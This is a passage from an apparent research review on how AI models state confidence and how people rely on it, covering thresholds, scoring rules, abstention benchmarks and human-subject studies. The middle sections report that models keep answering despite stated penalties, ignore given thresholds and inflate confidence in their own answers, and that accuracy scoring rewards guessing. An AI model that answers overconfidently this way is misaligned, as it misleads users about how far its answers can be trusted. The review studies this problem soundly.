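Bansal and colleagues assume that the person is equally accurate on every case. If questions that are hard for the AI are also hard for the person, h is lower for the AI's low-confidence answers, and a single threshold is no longer right for every answer.

The person must also know their own accuracy, h, and an error in h affects the threshold more than an error in c, the cost of their work. If the paralegal thinks she is right 90% of the time but is actually right 80% of the time, her threshold rises by ten points, to 85%. She will then redo answers that have an 80% chance of being right, and lose 0.2 on each. Misjudging the cost of her work by 0.1 would move the threshold by only 2.5 points. A hospital or law firm that wants staff to use confidence figures well may therefore need records of their accuracy as well as the AI's.

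A third assumption is that the person believes the stated confidence and chooses whatever has the higher expected payoff. Such a person never relies on answers with confidence below the threshold, so the AI's accuracy on those answers doesn't matter. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to maximise the payoff of the person and AI together, even if this lowered overall accuracy. They set the person's accuracy to 100%, the loss from doing the work to 0.5 and the loss from an error to 1, which gives a threshold of 75%.

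The optimised payoff depended on how much confidence the classifier placed in the right answer, and it usually rose. But the payoff from the actual outcomes fell on all four real data sets, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. For hospital deaths, the simpler classifier's optimised payoff rose by 0.066, while its actual payoff fell by 0.035. An AI's confidence can therefore score better on the measure used in training but lead to worse results, so developers should count right and wrong answers at the threshold, as net benefit does.

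### Is calibration worth less as AI improves?

An AI that is nearly always right gives people few wrong answers to avoid. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) formalizes this idea in an economic model, in which an AI's knowledge consists of points scattered at random along a line of tasks. Its answers are accurate near a known point and less accurate in the middle of a gap between points. The payoff from relying on an answer is 1 − (expected squared error)/q, where q is the error the user can tolerate, which is lower when the stakes are higher.

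The results depend on a single ratio, R, which is q divided by the average expected error. Always relying has a payoff of 1 − 1/R, so someone who knows only the average should use the AI if R is at least 1. A user who can see the expected error for each task relies only when it is below q. Gans proves that this user's advantage over someone who always relies shrinks as R grows. His formulas give these values:

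| R | Always rely | Rely only where the error is tolerable | Gain over always relying | Gain over the better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.000 | 0.180 | 1.180 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.552 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The last column compares the user with someone who can also choose never to use the AI. By this comparison, confidence information is most valuable at R = 1, where always relying and never relying are equally good. As an AI that is too unreliable to use everywhere improves, the value of better confidence information therefore rises until R = 1 and then falls. Similarly, a calibrated clinical model's advantage over the defaults is largest when the threshold equals the event rate.

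Gans calls the better-informed user calibrated, but knowing the expected error for each task also requires discrimination. The table therefore shows the combined value of calibration and discrimination, which is an upper limit on the value of recalibration alone.

Benchmarks can also make an AI seem further along this path than it is. Gans compares known points to the pylons of a bridge with one span of 2 metres and another of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on the longer span, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Similarly, users' tasks fall mostly in the larger gaps in an AI's knowledge. A benchmark that counts every gap equally would give an R twice as high as the one users experience. A developer who measured an R of 2 might conclude that confidence information was worth only 0.052, when it was worth 0.336 to users.

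### Rare errors with very high stakes

Gans's result holds the stakes constant, but people tend to give a more reliable AI more important work. If an office with an R of 4 starts using its assistant for tasks where it can tolerate only a quarter as much error, R falls back to 1. The value of good confidence information then rises from 0.002 to 0.336, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

How errors are spread also matters. Gans acknowledges that two AIs with the same average gap and the same relative variation in gap length may differ in how many catastrophic gaps they have. For example, an AI could be right on 99.5% of answers because 990 of every 1,000 are certain to be right and the other ten each have a 50% chance. The table shows the average payoff for someone who can abstain without penalty.

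| Loss from a wrong answer | Always rely | Rely on all but the ten doubtful answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.990 | 0.495 |
| 1,000 | −4.005 | 0.990 | 4.995 |

When a wrong answer loses 3, it hardly matters whether the AI identifies the doubtful answers, but when a wrong answer loses 1,000, always relying on the AI is worse than not using it, and the AI is usable only if its confidence is accurate. High accuracy is therefore a reason to stop improving calibration only if the expected harm from the remaining errors is also small.

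Calibration is hardest to establish when it is most valuable. With a loss of 1,000, the threshold for relying on the AI instead of abstaining is 99.9%. If an auditor checked 3,000 answers that the AI marked as 99.95% likely to be correct and found no errors, they could only just conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 such answers is wrong. Developers may not have 3,000 examples of a rare kind of question. Someone facing such high stakes may have to check every answer, however confident the AI is.

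### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Developers of general assistants don't know their users' thresholds. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which averages the net benefit of relying on the AI over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. In this report's terms, the score is the area under the decision curve for reliance.

The researchers start from the payoffs of 1, −t/(1 − t) and 0. Someone who trusts a stated confidence of s relies on the answer if their threshold t is at most s. A right answer earns 1 at each of these thresholds, or s altogether. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) at each of them, and adding up these losses from 0 to s gives a closed form:

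Score for a right answer = s

Score for a wrong answer = s + ln(1 − s)

A right answer stated with 90% confidence scores 0.90, and a wrong one scores −1.40. A wrong answer scores −3.62 at 99% and −8.21 at 99.99%, the highest confidence Wu and colleagues count. If an AI states confidence s and its true chance of being right is p, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). The derivative with respect to s is zero at s = p, so the AI does best by stating its true chance of being right.

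The score penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence. Suppose one model states 99.9% confidence in a right answer and in a wrong one, and another states 0.1% in both. Both models have a Brier score of about 0.50, but the first has an average Behavioral Alignment Score of −2.45 and the second has one of 0.0005, because almost nobody would rely on the second model's answers. That is appropriate if people lose nothing by abstaining. If the alternative to relying on the AI is expensive or inaccurate, the second model's underconfidence also does harm, which the score hardly reflects.

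Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on three benchmarks. All 12 had positive scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, ranging from 0.39 to 0.76, but negative scores on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. Never relying scores zero, so someone with a randomly chosen threshold would on average have done better to ignore every model's answers on SimpleQA. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, scores ranged from −6.52 for Phi-4 to 0.57 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

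The table gives the SimpleQA results for four of the models.

| Model | Right answers | ECE | Behavioral Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 0.527 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0% | 0.585 | −0.66 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 | 19.4% | 0.681 | −2.97 |

Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium have nearly the same accuracy and the same expected calibration error (ECE), and they rank their answers about equally well. Their scores differ because Llama 3.3 gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. That barely affects the ECE, but it harms people who rely only on almost certain answers.

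Wu and colleagues recalibrated stated confidence by fitting isotonic regression to 1,000 SimpleQA questions, then tested it on another 1,000. Llama 3.3's ECE fell from 0.681 to 0.015, and its score rose from −2.97 to 0.024. But assigning every answer a confidence of 19.4%, the model's overall accuracy, would have scored about 0.020. Recalibration therefore largely stopped the confidence figures from misleading people, but did little to help them identify the right answers.

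Llama 3.3's score rose to −0.25 without any recalibration when the researchers had it propose three candidate answers with a probability for each. Recalibration can also work with few examples. Using ten questions raised gpt-oss-120b's score from −0.66 to −0.07, and using 50 raised it to about zero.

### Should every threshold count equally?

Wu and colleagues give every threshold the same weight by default, but the loss from a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 100%. Of the 8.21 points that a wrong answer loses at 99.99% confidence, 6.81 (83%) come from thresholds above 90%. Differences between overconfident models therefore depend largely on users with extreme thresholds.

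The result also depends on the units. With the payoffs from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, where a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, an equal average over all thresholds is

(share of right answers − Brier score)/2

On this scale, a wrong answer loses 0.405 at 90% confidence and 0.500 at 99.99%, which is less than a quarter more. On Wu and colleagues' scale, the second loss is almost six times the first. Both scales lead every user to the same decisions and differ only in how much weight they give one user's loss relative to another's. Millard and colleagues found the same problem with adding up net benefit over several thresholds.

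Wu and colleagues also define a version that lets researchers choose the weights, and they prove that honest confidence still scores best under it. They tried two alternative weightings that give more weight to high thresholds, and neither changed the ranking of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Grok-3 on any of the three benchmarks. This is only mildly reassuring, because both alternatives still cover the whole range of thresholds and emphasise the high ones, which already dominate.

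A narrower range of thresholds could change the comparison. If all users have thresholds between 70% and 90%, they all rely on any answer stated with at least 90% confidence. A wrong answer does the same harm at 90% as at 99.99%, so the tendency that distinguished Llama 3.3 from Mistral Medium might make little difference. Developers who know roughly what their users need should average over that range, as Flores and colleagues recommend for the Brier score. The default version is more useful as a warning, because a strongly negative score means that a model is often almost certain when it is wrong.

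### Models that keep answering when errors are costly

A developer could have the model apply the threshold instead of the person, by telling it how bad a wrong answer is and letting it decide when to abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated penalty, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it has at least a 99% chance of being right.

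The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, since a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they lost heavily at high penalties.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold outside the model, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence in it was high enough. The next table gives the average payoff on Humanity's Last Exam, scaled by the size of the penalty, for penalties of 10 or more.

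| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied outside the model | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | 51% | 0.479 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | 67% | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | 89% | 0.499 |

The outside threshold improved the payoffs of all ten models, but none reached zero, the payoff for never answering. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have accurate estimates of their own uncertainty but fail to act on them. The claim of accuracy is too favorable for this benchmark, where every model's ECE was above 0.47. Gemini 3 Flash still lost points because it was often highly confident in wrong answers, which no threshold on its uncorrected confidence could fix.

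### Results from newer models

These models have since been replaced by newer ones. One explanation for their behaviour is that developers have long scored models by the share of questions they get right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this rewards guessing, because a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four leading models and found that they abstained more as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

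A model may abstain more without following the threshold it is given. Moon tested small open models and found that their abstention rate depended mostly on the prompt's wording rather than the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

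Moon also tested the models with a prompt that showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct and asked whether to give it. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. On a scale where exact compliance scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. Poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't explain this result, because the prompt told them how likely the answer was to be correct.

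Applying the threshold outside the models again worked better, but only when their confidence had been recalibrated on questions like those in the test. With that recalibration, Moon found that an outside threshold of 50% clearly beat the "I abstain" line. When he recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on a set about less familiar subjects, an outside threshold of 75% did worse than the line. Most of these models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models.

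UtilityBench covers 20 larger models, including several from 2026. Half of its 15,000 questions have an answer. A model should decline the other half because they rest on a false premise or lack information. Language models compared the questions to estimate how much harm a wrong answer to each would do. The overall score runs from 0 for the worst possible set of decisions to 1 for the best.

| Model | Answerable questions it got right | Unanswerable questions it declined | Overall score |
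|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5 but declined fewer of the questions it should have declined, and its overall score was slightly lower. Letting a model reason before answering had a similar effect. With reasoning switched on, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 got 73.7% of the answerable questions right instead of 60.5%, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 82.1% to 57.6%, and its overall score dropped from 0.748 to 0.691. GPT-5.6 Luna also got more answers right and declined fewer unanswerable questions with reasoning on, but its overall score rose from 0.699 to 0.732.

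These scores depend on the mix of questions. Few users ask unanswerable questions half the time, and someone who rarely asks them might get more from GPT-5.6 Sol than from Gemini 3.6 Flash. Lei and colleagues scored only whether each model answered, without asking for its confidence. Their results show that newer models can still answer too readily, but not how well a confidence threshold applied from outside the model would work.

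### What stated confidence measures

An outside threshold works only if stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence without being told that a second step would follow. Each model was then shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

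In four models that answered without reasoning first, numerical confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.68. It usually predicted which answers the model would later withhold better than that, typically by 0.20. The probabilities the models assigned internally to the answer options identified right answers better, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80. Kumaran found the same pattern for stated confidence in four reasoning models.

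A person who relies on answers marked 90% may therefore be selecting the ones the model tends to give rather than withhold, which are only somewhat more likely to be right. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues, because a model's confidence can predict which answers it withholds even if a larger penalty doesn't make it withhold more. Where developers can access the model's internal probabilities, these look like a better basis for a confidence figure.

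Models also seem to report more confidence in answers presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The stated percentage was on average 18 points higher when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own than when the same answer came from the user. That shift could move an answer from 65% to 83%, enough for the paralegal to rely on it. Attributing the answer to the user reduced overconfidence without retraining, though the 18-point average includes many wrong options that the models wouldn't have chosen themselves.

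### A test in medical triage

When patients ask an AI whether they need care, its choice between answering and holding back has direct consequences. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in September on 135 decisions from 62 cases. The models gave probabilities for four actions: asking for more information, or recommending self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care.

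| Model | ECE | Brier score (four actions) | Requests for information it got right, of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.133 | 0.630 | 3 |
| GPT Luna | 0.203 | 0.667 | 4 |
| Jev | 0.226 | 0.610 | 3 |
| GPT Sol | 0.241 | 0.632 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.317 | 0.793 | 0 |

GPT Sol chose the best actions overall, although three other models had a lower ECE. A forecast that ignored the patient and always gave each action's frequency in other cases had an ECE of 0.009, far better than any model's, but it would have recommended non-urgent care to everyone. With only 135 decisions, the smaller differences between the models could be due to chance.

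All five models usually recommended care when they should have asked for more information. You et al. then asked Jev separately whether it had enough information to make a recommendation. With a 50% cut-off, Jev now recognised 36 of the 37 decisions that needed more information, but it also flagged 54 of the 98 that didn't.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much trouble an extra question causes. Of the 90 decisions Jev flagged, 40% needed more information, compared with about 2% of the rest. By the net benefit rule, following the flags is better than never asking when the threshold is below 40%, and better than always asking when it is above about 2%. A service that would ask up to ten patients an extra question to avoid one premature recommendation has a threshold of 10%, so it should follow the flags even though most of them are false alarms.

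## What people do with an AI's stated confidence

The formula for the recalibration gain assumes that people compare the AI's stated confidence with their reliance threshold and act on the result. If they ignore the number or only half believe it, correcting it will improve their decisions less than the formula predicts. Experiments show how people respond, but to judge those responses, researchers need to know the best possible response.

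### Two kinds of loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual counts of over-reliance and under-reliance can contradict the overall result. If people with an AI's help do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet most of their errors may come from accepting its wrong answers, which counts as over-reliance.

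Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer, and then picks one of the two answers. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. The comparison uses four average payoffs:

- **B** is what people actually achieve.
- **R₀**, the baseline, comes from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better.
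- **R**, the benchmark, comes from choosing rationally case by case.
- **Rₘ** is the best payoff anyone could achieve with the same reliance level as the people in the experiment.

The shortfall from the benchmark then splits into two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ)/(R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B)/(R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. "Discrimination" here means the person's ability to tell good advice from bad, not the AI's ranking of cases.

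Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so one of them is right each time. The AI has high confidence in 50 of its answers, of which 40 are right, and low confidence in the other 50, of which 15 are right.

| Strategy | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 55 |
| Follow only the high-confidence answers (benchmark) | 75 |
| Follow 70 answers, including all 50 high-confidence ones | 67 |
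| Follow 40 high-confidence and 30 low-confidence answers | 57 |

The person in the last row follows the AI 70 times, when 50 would be best, and gets 8 fewer answers right as a result. She loses another 10 because she doesn't choose the best 70 times to follow it. The benchmark gets 20 more answers right than the baseline, so her reliance loss is 8/20, or 0.4, and her discrimination loss is 10/20, or 0.5.

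### What better calibration could recover

Suppose the AI labels the two groups 95% and 60%, and the person follows any answer labeled above 50%. She follows all 100 and gets 55 right. With the labels corrected to 80% and 30%, she would follow the AI only on the first group, answer the second herself, and get 75 right. The shortfall of 20 is entirely reliance loss, because anyone who always follows the AI gets 55 right.

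The same holds whenever a person applies one cut-off to confidence figures that rank the answers correctly. She then follows the best answers available at her reliance level, so miscalibration can cause only reliance loss, and recalibration can recover all of it. Recalibration reduces discrimination loss only if it changes the order of the answers. It would change the order for the paralegal whose AI was right more often at 70% confidence than at 80%, or for a pharmacist whose AI needed separate corrections for common and rare drugs. Recalibration doesn't help someone who decides by hunch instead of using the confidence figures.

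The corrected 80% and 30% are the AI's accuracy when the person disagrees with it. A figure calibrated over all questions is usually too high for those cases. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a person 70%, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in only 63% of their disagreements on yes-or-no questions. The person should still follow the AI, because 63% is more than half, but should expect to be wrong more often than the 80% figure suggests.

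### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and others, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this caused very little loss. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, so lowering the AI's confidence on every question would have helped little.

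The size of that discrimination loss is less certain. The main calculation treats each question as unique, so the rational decision-maker in effect knows the right answer, which no real person could match. Guo and colleagues' conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to avoid this problem.

In the second experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained hardly anything by sometimes overruling it. Participants did worse than the AI alone, so they would have done best to follow it every time, whatever confidence it stated.

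The third experiment, by Fogliato and others, tests the threshold assumption most directly. Participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. No fixed rule connected the two, and participants did better at estimating the probability than at making the prediction. If people don't apply a consistent threshold to their own probabilities, they are unlikely to apply one to an AI's.

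### Confidence ten points too low or too high

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied an AI's stated confidence without changing its answers. Participants judged whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 70% of the photos in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

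In the first experiment, 126 people judged ten practice photos without feedback and then 30 more. In the second, another 126 people judged the same number of photos, but the researchers told them beforehand whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned after each practice photo whether their answer was right, and after the last practice photo how accurate the AI had been. Both experiments had 42 people for each of the three kinds of AI.

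| | Confidence 60% | Confidence 70% | Confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain in accuracy, in percentage points** | | | |
| First experiment | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Second experiment | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| **Adoption of the AI's answer** | | | |
| First experiment | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Second experiment | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| **Misuse (switching to a wrong answer)** | | | |
| First experiment | 30% | 28% | 41% |
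| Second experiment | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| **Disuse (not switching to a right answer)** | | | |
| First experiment | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Second experiment | 80% | 73% | 80% |

The disuse rates may be less alarming than they look, because they seem to include photos on which the participant had already chosen the AI's answer and had no reason to switch.

In the first experiment, people gave about five more right answers per 100 photos when the AI's average stated confidence matched its accuracy. With 42 people in a group, each of these differences is uncertain by roughly three points either way, but the second experiment found almost the same differences. This is good evidence that people respond to an AI's stated confidence and that incorrect confidence leads to worse decisions.

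People without AI help were right on about 65% of the photos. From that baseline, participants would reach about 77% with the well-calibrated AI and 72% with either of the miscalibrated ones. Because 72% is above the 70% they would get by always following the AI, the miscalibrated AIs were not harmful in Van Calster and Vickers's sense, though they were harmful in the broader sense that correcting them would have helped.

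Someone who is right 65% of the time should follow an AI that is right 70% of the time. By that rule, labeling the AI's confidence as 60% would lead them to reject its advice, while labeling it as 80% wouldn't change their decision. Both labels made decisions worse, probably because participants were surer of some photos than others, so the confidence they needed from the AI before following it varied by photo. The first experiment fits this explanation, since the adoption rate rose steadily with the AI's confidence instead of jumping at one point.

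### Why a warning didn't help

In the first experiment, only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised that its confidence was miscalibrated. Most thought it was about right. When participants received a warning and feedback, about three quarters recognised the miscalibration, but their accuracy hardly improved.

People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers after the warning, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Their trust in the AI's accuracy fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although its accuracy was the same. People with the underconfident AI should have relied on it more once they knew, but their adoption rate rose only from 40% to 45%, which could be chance. Their trust in its accuracy also fell. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge the AI as they would a colleague, taking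 overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

The wording of the warning may also have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the actual gap was 10. A participant who took the example literally would have corrected too much. The experiment didn't test telling people how many points to subtract. Until someone does, adjusting the stated confidence before users see it looks safer than relying on them to correct it.

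Li and colleagues call an AI well calibrated if its average confidence equals its accuracy. Each photo's confidence could be up to 15 points above or below that average, so an AI could meet this definition even if answers marked 80% weren't right 80% of the time. The results show the effect of shifting all the confidence figures by ten points, the kind of error that intercept correction fixes.

### Fact-checking with a calibrated AI

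*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examines what people do when an AI is calibrated at every level of confidence and they know it. In the experiment, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers recalibrated against the known answers. Participants could search the web, earned a bonus for accuracy and saw the right answer after each of 30 statements. The researchers explained in the instructions that the AI was calibrated and checked that participants understood this.

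Agarwal and colleagues used these judgments to estimate V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI gives them a probability x of being true. Someone who simply follows the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Participants' accuracy, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
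| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

A rational person would never be less accurate than the AI, because they could always follow it. Participants were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure, but less accurate when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. These effects nearly cancelled out over all statements, so participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%.

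This loss is invisible to the recalibration formula, which would give a gain of zero because the AI's probabilities were already correct.

### Too much weight on one's own evidence

Participants could have gone wrong by trusting the AI too little or their own research too much. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues ran a second stage in which 2,000 people judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. The judgments made without it showed how informative people's own research was, which let the researchers estimate how people combined that research with the AI's probability.

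In the simplest version of their model, the weights apply to log-odds, and a weight of 1 on each source is right if the two are independent. Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI puts a statement at 70%, and a participant's own research puts it at 35%. The correct weights of 1 give a combined probability of 56%, so the best answer is "true". The participants' weights give 42%, so they would answer "false".

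Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. These estimates assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way, but a simpler check also points to overconfidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

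Professionals may make the opposite mistake and give the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study of radiologists, who gave their own judgment a weight of 0.87, which is nearly right, but gave the AI only 0.26. In either case, a developer can't fix the problem by making the AI's probabilities more accurate. Exaggerating the probabilities might offset the mistake, though people may learn to discount the exaggeration.

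Participants also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when it gave a 50% chance of being true. This did little harm. Their own evidence became noticeably less accurate only for statements the AI rated as probably false, where their evidence favored the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

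If people do worse than the AI when it is confident, a designer can let the AI decide those cases alone and leave the uncertain ones to people. Agarwal and colleagues used V(x) to work out the best cut-offs and tested several arrangements in the second stage.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the exact probability | 72.3% |
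| People decide everything, with one of three average probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's probability raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when they decided every case. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, people were left with the uncertain ones, where its probability is little help. Showing it for those cases added only 0.2 points, which may be chance.

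One arrangement sorted statements into likely false, uncertain and likely true, and showed people only the average percentage for each statement's group (24%, 57% or 81%). These people did as well as those who saw exact percentages. Refining an assistant's confidence from 78% to 81% is therefore unlikely to change much for users like these.

Calibration is more clearly useful for deciding whether the AI or a person handles each case. In the best arrangement, the AI decided whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%. Those cut-offs make sense only if the probabilities are accurate, but as with clinical models, a designer with outcome records could set equivalent ones on uncalibrated scores.

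In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how these results would change with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. They assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best arrangement would have people decide 13.9% of the statements and Sol the rest, for an accuracy of 86.7%, barely better than Sol alone. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 had a wrong or ambiguous label in the answer key, so its real lead over people is probably larger.

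These participants were amateurs checking neutral facts. People with knowledge the AI lacks, such as a doctor who has examined the patient, could add more.

### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists each rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After each rating, the dermatologists saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images.

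The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%).

Most of this is what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Always following the AI would have been right in 1,384 of these 1,953 cases, while the dermatologists were right in 626. They followed the AI only 221 times, and even if they had chosen those cases perfectly, they would have been right in only 790. In the law-school experiment, by contrast, people followed the AI about often enough but in the wrong cases.

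The dermatologists mostly didn't act on the AI's stated confidence, and poor calibration wasn't the cause. The AI's ratings were always between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, which amounts to 75% to 85% confidence in its answer, and it was right 79% of the time. Its stated confidence was therefore right on average, and it was higher than the dermatologists' own accuracy. But Küper and colleagues set each rating at random within that range, so the ratings didn't help identify which answers were wrong.

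Some features of the study may have made the dermatologists look more stubborn than they would be in a clinic. The researchers chose the AI's five errors without regard to difficulty, so it may have misjudged lesions that were obvious to a specialist, which would reduce anyone's trust. Also, a dermatologist who moved partway towards the AI's rating counted as switching only if the new rating fell in the range for the right answer. Still, the gap between 10% and what the AI's accuracy justified is too large for these features to explain easily.

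### Confidence in words

Chatbots often express confidence in phrases such as "I think" or "I'm certain" instead of percentages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested how people respond to such phrases in English, French, German and Japanese. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each language other than English and gave them hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. Participants saw only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

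The researchers also measured how often three models from 2024 were wrong when they expressed strong certainty. The table gives the results for two of them.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when strongly worded | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B was wrong when strongly worded | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

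Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate the risk that someone relies on a wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the risk is 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. They call this overreliance, but whether people rely too much depends on the reliance threshold. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, and people relied on two thirds of them. Someone who would accept an 80% chance of a right answer to save a search should have relied on all of them. The same person should have looked up everything Llama answered in Japanese, because those answers were right only 30% of the time.

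The same bilingual people were also more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is a normal courtesy in Japanese. So although the models hedged more in Japanese, this didn't necessarily make Japanese users safer. A developer who calibrates the phrase "I think" for English readers can't assume that a translation will lead to the same decisions, though a percentage would at least avoid the translation problem.

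### One figure or many

A single percentage may hide which parts of a long answer are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three levels of detail for showing uncertainty on 192 people who were not medical professionals. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups saw either one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word that showed the model's uncertainty about it.

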